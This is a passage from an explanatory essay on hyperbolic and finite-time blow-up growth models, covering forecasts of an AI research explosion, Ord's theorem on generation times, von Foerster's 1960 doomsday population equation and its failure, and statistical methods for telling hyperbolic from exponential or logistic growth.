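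Thorstad's last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He is right that nobody should measure intelligence by transistor count. But the objection doesn't remove a blow-up date, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm, and chess ratings are logarithmic.

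### Weak links

Thorstad takes his bottleneck argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a programmer speeds up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit and can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They combine the outputs of separate tasks, Y1, Y2 and so on, into total output Y:

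Y = (Y1^((σ−1)/σ) + Y2^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks substitute poorly for each other, and Jones and Tonetti call the scarcest ones weak links. When σ is 1/2, the formula reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y1 + 1/Y2 + …, the same arithmetic as adding up the times of an algorithm's steps. If ten tasks each have an output of 10, total output is 1. Raising the output of nine of them to infinity raises total output only to 10.

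Even if machines' output on their tasks grew to infinity in finite time, total output would stay finite as long as people still did at least one essential task at a finite rate. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people must still decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data and simulate two futures. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. The numbers are preliminary and depend on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks industry had automated in each year, which the economists call a "heroic measurement".

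The gap between six years and several decades comes largely from assumptions about automation. Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated from the start, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model automation spreads gradually and depends on the ideas that earlier automation produced. Davidson and colleagues also report that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. Neither side disputes that weak links hold back growth while they last. Software research may well have fewer weak links than a whole economy, so a blow-up there could arrive long before one in incomes, if either arrives at all.

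### Steps of fixed length

Jones's equation also assumes that every improvement, however small, speeds up the next one immediately. In practice, an AI company has to find the improvement, test it and build it into a system before that system can help with further research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and argues that leaving it out makes blow-ups look much easier to achieve than they are.

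The effect shows up when a quantity A grows at a rate of 0.1·A² per year. If growth is smooth, A goes from 1 to infinity in ten years. If the gains instead arrive at the end of each cycle, a yearly cycle adds 0.1·A², and a shorter cycle adds the corresponding fraction of that amount.

| Length of cycle | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.80 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| One month | 1.98 | 8.5 | 35 |
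| One day | 2.00 | 9.9 | 580 |
| Zero (smooth equation) | 2.00 | 10 | no value |

Solving the smooth equation in a spreadsheet with yearly steps gives the same numbers as the yearly row, and they are misleading as a solution to that equation. But if a research cycle really takes a year, these numbers are correct and the smooth equation is the approximation.

No growth rule can produce a blow-up if its steps have a fixed length. Only finitely many steps fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. This holds even for the rule "add e^A each year". Starting from 1, A grows to about 3.7, then 45, then 3 × 10^19, and then a number with more than 10^19 digits. Shortening the cycles can't produce a blow-up either if they have a minimum length. Even if that minimum is one second, a century contains only finitely many cycles.

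Ord finds the same result for smooth growth with a fixed delay. Suppose that the speed of growth today depends on the level a year ago. Throughout the first year, the speed then depends only on past values, which are finite, so the quantity is finite at the end of that year. The same argument covers the second year, the third and every later one. (The memory-induced blow-up that Ichida describes is possible because the memory there includes the immediate past.)

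Growth can still be extremely fast without a blow-up date. With monthly cycles, the quantity in the table goes from 35 in year 10 to more than 10^75 in year 11. The smooth equation wrongly predicts that the quantity becomes infinite, but it gives a good idea of when growth becomes this fast.

### Ord's theorem

Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement for a blow-up when growth comes in steps. There is a blow-up date if and only if

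- the durations of the cycles have a finite sum (the Zeno condition), and
- the gains from the cycles have an infinite sum.

A finite-time blow-up requires that the cycle durations have a finite sum and that the gains do not. If the durations have no finite sum, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave the quantity finite. If the gains have a finite sum, the quantity can never exceed its starting value plus that sum, however many cycles take place.

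The two conditions together are enough to produce a vertical asymptote. Since the gains have an infinite sum, the quantity passes any given level after a finite number of cycles. Those cycles all finish before the date on which the whole infinite series of cycles would end. The quantity therefore passes every level before that date, which is the vertical asymptote.

Ord uses two processes to show how sharp the division is. In the first, the nth cycle lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A.

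| | Multiply A by 2^A | Add 1/n to A |
|---|---|---|
| Length of nth cycle | 1/n years | 1/n^1.01 years |
| A after four cycles, starting from 1 | a number with 620 digits | 3.1 |
| Total time for all cycles | infinite | about 101 years |
| Blow-up date? | No | Yes |

The feeble gains of 1/n are enough because they form the harmonic series, whose sum is infinite.

Ord takes the comparison to show that generation time drives singular growth. A curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if its slope also grows without bound. In a staircase, the slope is the height of a step divided by its width. If the width is fixed, the staircase never becomes vertical at a finite date, however fast the heights increase.

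But the example also shows that a blow-up date can mean little in practice. A year before its blow-up, the feeble process has reached only about 460, after roughly 10^200 cycles. The other process, which has no blow-up date, passed that level in its third cycle, less than two years after it began, so it should be far more worrying to someone concerned about sudden changes in AI.

### Why a falling doubling time is not enough

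Forecasters usually track doubling times, and Ord warns against treating these as generation times. For growth in steps, the doubling time is the length of a cycle divided by the number of doublings that the cycle achieves:

D = T / log2(A after the cycle / A before it)

The doubling time can fall because T, the length of a cycle, gets shorter or because each cycle produces more doublings. Under the rule "add 0.1·A² each year", T is always one year. In the fifteenth year A grows about 41-fold, which is 5.4 doublings, so the average doubling time is 68 days. It falls to 34 days the next year and 17 the year after, and keeps halving toward zero. A still doesn't blow up, because each cycle takes a full year.

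A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is a sign of superexponential growth but not of singular growth. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would need to know whether AI companies are completing each research cycle faster or just gaining more from each one.

### Cycles from decades to seconds

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also happens in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them and the volume rises like a staircase, but the steps are so short that a smooth equation usually describes it well enough. Ord's examples of cycles in AI research have a much wider range:

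- Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades.
- Designing a better process for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its abilities, takes months.
- Designing a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, can take seconds.

The fastest cycles affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An AI system could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model inside stays the same. Hardware loops have more room for improvement, and Forethought gives them the best odds of sustaining acceleration. But they involve factories and equipment, so it is hard to imagine their cycles shrinking to days, let alone to zero.

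Adding researchers does not necessarily shorten a cycle. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that assigns more and more of today's engineers to doubling its productivity. No number of them could do it in ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. A constant λ, by contrast, implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

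Trammell's alternative is to limit useful research effort by the technology for dividing up and coordinating work, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. There are three cases:

- If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology that the research is advancing, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
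- If it only keeps up ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable. But an estimate of λ/β above 1 is no longer enough to conclude that one will happen, and hardly anyone has measured how quickly research is becoming easier to divide.

### Can retraining time keep falling?

Defenders of the smooth models can reply that every model simplifies. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that they treat growth as continuous although it comes in small steps. The table of cycle lengths suggests that this approximation works well while the quantity's doubling time is much longer than a cycle, and fails as the two become similar.

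By that standard, the approximation is poor for pretraining. In one of Eth and Davidson's illustrations, with λ/β equal to 3, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Pretraining the most powerful models can take several months in large data centres. If every doubling required a new pretraining run, even the first would take longer than a month. The timetable would be conceivable if the doublings came from fine-tuning, scaffolds or changes to an existing model, though these might not yield enough doublings.

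Eth and Davidson's main answer is that training can get faster too. If a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times more efficient, they could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. The length of a run is also partly a commercial choice, and when progress is very fast, a long run produces a model that is soon out of date. Eth and Davidson argue that if each run can be somewhat shorter than the last, training times could approach zero, so retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. They acknowledge that constantly shortening the runs might use up too much of the efficiency gain.

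Making each run "somewhat shorter" is not enough for a literal blow-up, because runs that shrink only as fast as the terms of the harmonic series take infinite time in total. Cutting each run to a third of the length of the one before does satisfy the Zeno condition, since a first run of 2 months gives a total of 2 / (1 − 1/3) = 3 months. The fifteenth run would then last about a second, and training would have to be about 5 × 10^20 times more efficient by that point. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient after AI takes over the research. If the same limits apply to training, there is room for four to eleven thirtyfold improvements, and the last run would take about 18 hours after four improvements or half a minute after eleven.

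Ord likewise expects training times to reach a floor, and thinks it highly unlikely that the length of any important cycle can get arbitrarily close to zero. He seems right, and Eth and Davidson do not claim that the series could go on forever. Their case needs only a few rounds, each much shorter than the last, and Ord's theorem does not rule that out. He also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. If AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

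Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

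## World population: a forecast of infinity for November 2026

Researchers have almost no long record against which to check growth equations for AI research, but they have about two thousand years of records for world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) forecast in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, that if population kept growing as it had since the time of Christ, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day, there were about 8.3 billion people.

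### The equation and the birthday

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the first century to the 1950s, and looked for the hyperbola that fitted them best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years, so the bracket is the time left before the blow-up. The paper gives a margin of error for each constant:

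- blow-up date: 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
- number on top: 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
- power: 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The curve solves dN/dt = k·N^r with r = 1 + 1/0.99, or about 2.01, so it has nearly the same shape as the r = 2 hyperbola in the earlier examples. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left until November 2026, which came to 1.5% a year in 1960. Each doubling takes half the remaining time (the paper prints 44.5%, but its formula gives 50%). The population estimates typically lie about 7% from the curve.

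The decimal .87 puts the blow-up in the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in the *Newsweek* article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The estimate has an error of 5.5 years either way, so any of about 4,000 days between mid-2021 and mid-2032 would have been just as defensible.

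The authors took the rough date more seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the equation and the population figures of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put the error for a prediction made in 1960 at about 10 years. Each error is between a seventh and a quarter of the time then left until the date. But the calculation assumes that every ruler already had the right equation, and choosing the equation is the hard part.

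The curve fails far enough back in time. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. Because the growth rate per person is nearly proportional to the population, a very small population would hardly grow. Von Foerster and colleagues note the failure themselves, with some amusement.

The last years of the curve were impossible too, because human reproduction takes time. National birth rates rarely exceed about 50 a year per 1,000 inhabitants, so even if nobody died, the population would grow by at most about 5% a year. The formula's growth rate passes 5% in 2007. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula has the population doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is shorter than a pregnancy. In Ord's terms, human reproduction has a minimum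 generation time, which alone rules out a literal blow-up.

The crowding that the paper warned of would also have come very late. The formula gives 179 billion people a year before the blow-up and one person per square metre of land only about 11 hours before it.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

In most species, crowding slows population growth because each animal has to compete with more others for food and space. The logistic curve includes this slowdown, and it describes the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well. In the twentieth century, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others applied it to people and predicted a series of upper limits. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (2021), the world's population passed each of them without levelling off.

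Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people differ from other creatures because they can communicate. In their game-theoretic argument, creatures that cannot communicate compete individually for a limited supply, but communication lets them form coalitions, until the whole population in effect plays as one against nature. A larger coalition may be more capable, and so may improve everyone's living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with some power of the population, which they estimated from the data as 1.01. This makes the rate per person almost exactly proportional to the population, and total growth almost exactly proportional to its square. *Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983) later found the same dependence on the square of the population.

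A logistic equation with a moving population ceiling can give the same result. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) assume that the number of people the Earth can support depends on the current population, since people clear new land and invent fertilisers and vaccines. If this ceiling rises faster than the population, it never holds growth back, and the equation becomes a power law with r above 1.

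None of these arguments explains in detail how larger numbers help. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993, in a paper on population growth and technological change over the last million years. In its simplest form it has two assumptions:

- Technology limits population. There are always as many people as the current level of technology, A, can feed, so N = c·A.
- Technology comes from people. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and one person's use of an idea does not stop others from using it. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the population: dA/dt = g·N·A.

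Since N is proportional to A, it must grow at the same rate, which gives

dN/dt = g·N²

So r is 2, the value von Foerster's group had found by fitting a curve. More people have more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people, who then have still more ideas. If each extra worker on the same land adds less food than the one before, the constant changes but the exponent stays at 2.

Kremer also tested the feedback loop between population and technology by comparing regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Around 1500, before regular contact resumed, the larger landmasses, which had started with more people, had more advanced technology and denser populations. This is better evidence for the loop than another close fit to the population curve would be, though it rests on only a few regions.

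S. V. Tsirel objects to the assumption of equal inventiveness, arguing that most inventions came from a few places, often small ones, at particular times, such as ancient Greece, Song China and Renaissance Italy. That makes the model a poor guide to any one century, but it may still hold on average over thousands of years.

The population figures are a more awkward problem. In October 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall reassessed the 1960 forecast in an essay in *Science*. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), which draws on the essay, notes that estimates for early periods depend on sparse archaeology and on assumptions about technology, land use and density. If a historian estimates a past population partly from the technology people had, some of the agreement between technology and population comes from the method of estimation.

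### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

*Science* printed letters about the article for months. Critics doubted that such growth was physically possible and complained that the equation left out economic and technological adaptation. Demographers also objected to the method. Von Foerster's group used only the world total, whereas demographers normally make separate assumptions about births and deaths for each age group and region.

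Von Foerster defended the article energetically, and on one occasion he overreacted. According to *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), a historian's account based on von Foerster's papers, he wrote a withering reply to a letter, learned just before publication that the letter was a joke, and had to revise his reply in a hurry.

For nearly three decades, population matched or exceeded his forecast. James Serrin reported in *Science* in 1975 that doomsday was on target. In a 1987 update in the same journal, the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby found that population was still ahead of schedule. (Both are listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*.) Conventional forecasts, by contrast, were too low throughout the 1960s and 1970s, according to TechSpot.

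The table compares the formula with the dates Johansen and Sornette give for each new billion, and with the United Nations figure of 8.3 billion for October 2026, cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Each growth rate is the yearly average since the previous row.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in the formula | Actual growth |
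|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 | | |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| October 2026 | about 2,100 | 8.3 | 23% | 1.2% |

People disagree about when the forecast failed. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says it was on track through 1973, TechSpot says until the late 1970s, and MacEachern told *Newsweek* until about 1993. As the table shows, the answer depends on whether one compares population size or growth rate. The formula's population figure was 11% too low in 1974, 6% too low in 1987, and almost exactly right around 1993, when the two curves crossed. But by then the formula's growth rate was about 3% a year, twice the real rate.

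The forecast of the total therefore looked best about 25 years after the trend it relied on had ended. A total is the sum of all past growth, so it changes slowly, while a growth rate can turn within a few years. Someone who checked only the total in 1987 would have had good reason to think the equation was working, but the growth rate had been falling for well over a decade while the equation required it to rise. Demographers followed births and deaths separately, which was a better way to notice this, even though their forecasts of the total had been worse.

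### The demographic transition

The demographic transition, in which a country moves from high birth and death rates to low ones, broke the last link in Kremer's loop, from better technology to more people. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve. Birth rates fall later, often decades later, and in between the population grows very fast. After that, greater wealth and inventiveness no longer lead to more children. People may go on having ideas at the same rate, but the ideas make them richer or longer-lived instead of more numerous.

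The transition also explains why population was above the formula's curve in 1975. Death rates had dropped quickly in much of the world while birth rates were still high in many countries. This pushed annual growth to its peak of 2.1% in 1970, when the formula gave 1.7%. The forecast's early success therefore came partly from the process that was about to end the trend, so it was poor evidence that the trend would continue.

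According to TechSpot, the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s. By the 1980s, women in developed countries were having too few children to replace their own generation, and birth rates were falling faster in the developing world. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

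Von Foerster had heard this explanation within weeks of publication. MacEachern found a letter to him, dated November 1960, from a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the article in *Time*. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon take care of itself. She had two teenage daughters and was unwillingly pregnant again, and she described neighbours in worse situations. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all of it. His equation left out women's control over how many children they had, and neither of them could have known how quickly that would change.

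A model like Kremer's can include birth rates, and his own fuller version lets population growth slow once incomes are high enough, which removes the blow-up. The simple version has become harder to defend even as an account of the past. When Birchenall's reassessment added United Nations figures up to 2023, the positive relationship between population size and growth weakened. The added decades are a tiny part of the million years covered, but they include by far the largest populations, so they have a large effect on any estimate of how growth changes as population rises. The simplest reading is that the relationship held for a very long time, in societies where most people were poor, and then stopped.

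### A later date from the same kind of curve

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with data up to 1998. Fitting a plain power law and letting the date vary, they got 2078, with a power of 1.9 instead of 0.99, which means a returns exponent of about 1.5 instead of 2. The new date differs from the original by more than nine times the 1960 margin of error. That margin of 5.5 years included only the uncertainty in estimating the date from the data, assuming the equation was right.

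They didn't trust 2078 either, because many combinations of date and power fitted almost equally well. When they fixed the date in advance and moved it from 2030 to 2050, the fit improved for recent centuries and got worse for early ones. They then added waves to the curve, spaced closer together as the date approaches, and arrived at 2052, plus or minus 10 years. They found the same date for world economic output. The waves follow some of the ups and downs in the data, but any extra freedom in a curve improves its fit, so a better fit alone does not make the date more reliable.

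The predicted date of the blow-up has also moved later as population has grown. For a hyperbola with r = 2, the time left equals the length of the latest doubling. Population went from 2 to 4 billion between 1927 and 1974, which implies a blow-up in 2021. It went from 3 to 6 billion between 1960 and 1999, which implies 2038, and from 4 to 8 billion between 1974 and 2022, which implies 2070. The date moved 17 years later in the 25 years from 1974 to 1999 and 32 years later in the next 23 years, so the blow-up was further away in 2022 than in 1999.

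Johansen and Sornette read the date as the centre of a change to a new kind of growth, not as the moment when population would become infinite. They expected friction and the finite size of the world to smooth out the change. They observed that the growth rate had already peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the date, and that 80 years is only about 4% of the two thousand years in the data. That is a fair description of the history, but it would have been little help to a planner, for whom 80 years is a lifetime. Growth had also been slowing for three decades when their paper appeared, so they could find the change in existing data without using the curve to foresee it.

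### Prediction or warning?

Writers still disagree about what von Foerster meant. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the need for birth control. MacEachern lists a warning, a satire of population fears and a mathematical parlour trick as possible readings, and adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician. In an early draft, people were going to "choke" on doomsday, which the printed version changed to the funnier "squeezed to death".

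Birchenall's essay led the complexity researcher Luis Rocha, who had known von Foerster, to defend him. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing von Foerster's paper with him and calls it tongue-in-cheek. Rocha says it was meant to show that extending a fixed model into the future of an adaptive system is hopeless, and to urge people to limit population growth before the limits of a finite planet did.

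The 1960 paper mostly supports Rocha. Its subtitle forecasts an infinite population only if growth continues as before, and it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. The authors calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mention laws and heavy taxes on larger families among the suggestions being made at the time, but do not make clear how much compulsion they would accept.

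But the paper also makes claims that can be judged whether its date was a prediction or a joke. The authors claimed that food would not limit population growth. They had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up for at least three more generations, and so far it mostly has. They also based their equation on the claim that a population able to communicate grows faster the larger it gets, which has been wrong since about 1970. Birchenall and Rocha therefore do not really contradict each other, since one is judging the equation and the other von Foerster's purpose in using it.

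The peoplo-stat has not arrived, although birth rates have fallen by about half, as the authors wanted, and far more easily than they expected. Population is still growing, because death rates have fallen too, and nothing is holding it at a chosen level. Like a thermostat, a peoplo-stat would also have to work in both directions. DeGeurin writes that in South Korea, Japan and much of Western Europe, demographers now worry that births have fallen too low. No mechanism has appeared that brings them back up.

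## Telling a hyperbola from an exponential or an S-curve in data

The quickest way to look for a blow-up date is to plot one over the quantity against time. If growth is hyperbolic with r = 2, the points lie on a falling straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up date. If growth is exponential, they lie on a curve that flattens toward zero without reaching it. If growth is logistic, they level off above zero, at one over the ceiling.

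*The Mathematics of Population Growth* (Yakovenko, 2024) uses this plot for world population from 10,000 BC to 2022. From some time between 1600 and 1700, the points follow a straight line towards 2026, but by the end of the twentieth century they bend away from it. Yakovenko then fitted a formula with a rounded peak, which gives a maximum of slightly more than 8 billion in 2026 and a fall of about 30% over the next 28 years. Population was still rising when the data ended, so the fall comes entirely from the formula, which is symmetrical about its peak.

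The reciprocal plot makes late errors look small. One over the population in billions was 0.5 in 1927 and 0.12 in 2026, when the line should have reached zero. That gap looks modest on the plot, but zero corresponds to an infinite population, and the actual population was 8.3 billion.

If r is not 2, plotting one over the quantity against time no longer gives a straight line, and forecasters rarely know r beforehand. They can instead try many candidate dates for t*. For each one, they plot the logarithm of the quantity against the logarithm of the time left until t* and measure how far the points lie from the best straight line. They keep the date with the closest fit, and the slope of its line gives r. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that von Foerster's group chose its date somewhat informally and then fitted the other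 constants in this way.

A third method tests the pattern of growth before estimating a blow-up date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes plotting the logarithm of the speed of growth against the logarithm of the level, within a moving window of recent data. The slope is the elasticity, which must exceed 1 by more than its margin of error to pass the test. Growth at a speed of y·log y, where y is the level, could pass at any level, although it has no blow-up date.

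### Three curves through the same two points

All these methods depend on small bends in the data. The three curves in the table all start at 100 and reach 125 in year 20.

| Year | Logistic (ceiling at 200) | Exponential | Hyperbolic (t* at year 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 112.7 | 111.8 | 111.1 |
| 20 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 50 | 156 | 175 | 200 |
| 90 | 182 | 273 | 1,000 |

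During the first 20 years, the three curves differ by at most about 1.4%. Few economic or technological statistics are that accurate, so a forecaster with 20 years of data could justifiably fit any of the three.

Suppose the forecaster has only the readings for years 0, 10 and 20, and fits the power law dy/dt = k·y^r to them. The readings for year 0 (100) and year 20 (125) are exact, but the one for year 10 is slightly uncertain.

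| Reading in year 10 | Fitted r | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 110.0 | 3.65 | year 45 |
| 111.1 | 2.00 | year 100 |
| 111.5 | 1.44 | year 216 |
| 112.0 | 0.72 | never |

A change of less than 2% in one reading moves the date from year 45 to never. More readings would average out some of the noise, but not errors that affect many readings the same way.

Fixing r at 2 makes the date much steadier. A 2% error in the final reading then moves it only between years 93 and 109. But the forecaster gets this stability by assuming the shape of the curve, which is what is in dispute.

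### A Tuesday in 2034

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, searched for a blow-up date in five AI statistics and attached a countdown to the result. The blog post is partly a joke, but it shows its working and reports what went wrong. The five series were:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- tokens (the word fragments that models process) per dollar, on a logarithmic scale
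- the time between releases of leading models
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous 12 months
- the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot

Pedersen fitted the hyperbola k/(t* − t) + c to each series, letting k and c differ between series but keeping t* the same. The best-fitting t* was always the latest date the search allowed. A short stretch of a hyperbola with a very distant asymptote is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the series well.

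So Pedersen changed the rule to search each series separately and count it only if the fit was best at some finite date and got worse on either side. Only the series of papers on emergence passed, and its best fit was a Tuesday in 2034. Without that series, the best-fitting date was again at the edge of the search range. The Copilot series had only two data points, so a curve with two free constants fit it perfectly at any date. When a reader found three wrong exam scores, Pedersen corrected them, and the date didn't change by even a millisecond because the exam had never influenced it.

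Even the one peak is weak evidence of a hyperbola, because the test compares a hyperbola with a straight line, and any curve that bends upwards will fit better than a line. A hyperbola can also give a blow-up date for growth that never blows up. One of Pedersen's form that matches the exponential e^(t/10) at years 0, 10 and 20 blows up in year 32, and one that matches it at years 0, 20 and 40 blows up in year 46. A hyperbola fitted to the first 20 years of the parabola t² blows up in year 30. To show that the papers were growing hyperbolically, Pedersen needed to show that a hyperbola fitted them better than an exponential did.

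Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. The data don't support that contrast very well. The logarithm of tokens per dollar follows a straight line, which means tokens per dollar are growing exponentially, and an exam score cannot go above 100%, so it could never have shown a blow-up. The 2034 date mainly reflects a large increase in how often researchers wrote about emergence. Pedersen accepts that the number of papers will not become infinite and treats the date as the point by which the trend has to break.

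### Information technology since the nineteenth century

Longer records should make the shape of growth clearer. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examines six measures of progress: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and a cost-adjusted version of each. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They contain only record-breaking values, so they follow the best technology of each period, from punch cards to optical discs and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

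The researchers fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter equal to 1 − r in the power law. The curve is exponential when the parameter is zero and has a blow-up date when it is negative. They also allowed for correlation between errors close together in time, which simpler methods do not account for. The parameter was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so they rejected steady exponential growth.

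This does not establish a blow-up, because every curve in the family that grows faster than an exponential has a blow-up date. The researchers therefore tried two alternatives with no blow-up date, a pair of exponentials in which a faster one takes over from a slower one in some year, and a double exponential. They ranked the curves by a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse in four. But the differences were too small to choose between the curves, and the errors in the blow-up dates were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

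Nagy and colleagues did not trust the pair of exponentials either, although it scored better. A forecaster who allows one change of trend can't rule out another, or predict from the curve when it would come.

They also warned that how well a curve fits past data is a poor guide to how well it forecasts. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* describes a later comparison across many industries, in which several of them took part. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, gave the most accurate predictions. A plain exponential was nearly as accurate over a few decades, so it could still be good enough for forecasts of ordinary length, even though the researchers had rejected it as a description of a century of computing.

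### World output with random shocks

Roodman fitted gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series rises from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion at 1990 prices. In an ordinary power law, the starting level fixes the whole path and therefore the date. Roodman's model adds random shocks, so that the percentage growth rate at any moment has three parts:

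growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

The first part rises with output, y. Growth tends to blow up if B, the returns exponent minus 1, is above zero. The second part, δ, is a steady gain or loss that doesn't depend on the size of the economy.

Shocks matter more in hyperbolic growth than in exponential growth because they change all later growth rates. The hyperbola 10/(10 − t), for example, reaches 2 in year 5 and blows up in year 10. If a disaster halves it to 1 in year 5, it needs another 10 years to blow up instead of 5, and the date moves to year 15. If an invention doubles it to 4 instead, the date moves to year 7.5. If shocks occur continuously, each run of the model has its own blow-up date, and many runs give a distribution of dates.

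*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows 20 such runs, all starting from the actual figure for 10,000 BC. One blows up by 3000 BC, and others still have not by AD 5000. The median blow-up date is 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019 narrows the range and moves the median to 2047, give or take 16 years. Under the fitted model, the world economy has only one chance in 10^69 of never blowing up, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make a blow-up possible instead of certain.

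The estimate of B is 0.55, so r is about 1.55. Other choices of data give other medians:

| Data | Median blow-up date |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2047 |
| Output since 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output since 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| Population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

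The fourth row is the most damaging to the hyperbolic model. The model's predicted blow-up date was 2031 (31 years away) with data up to 2000, and 2047 (28 years away) with data up to 2019. The date moved 16 years later as data were added, much as it does when a hyperbola is fitted to exponential growth.

By 2019, world economic growth was already too slow to fit the model. With r at 1.55, the formula for t* requires growth of about 6.5% a year when the blow-up is 28 years away. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate with the same r, the model would put the blow-up around 2070.

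Roodman found the same mismatch by refitting the model to the data before each date and comparing the next figure with its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, while the last four figures, from 1990 on, were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. These runs of similar errors suggest that the industrial revolution and the steady growth since the mid-twentieth century were both real departures from the pattern.

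Roodman notes that Robin Hanson had earlier fitted similar data with a sum of exponentials, in which faster-growing terms overtake slower ones at the great economic revolutions. This resembles the pair of exponentials that fitted the information technology data well, and a sum of finitely many exponentials has no blow-up date.

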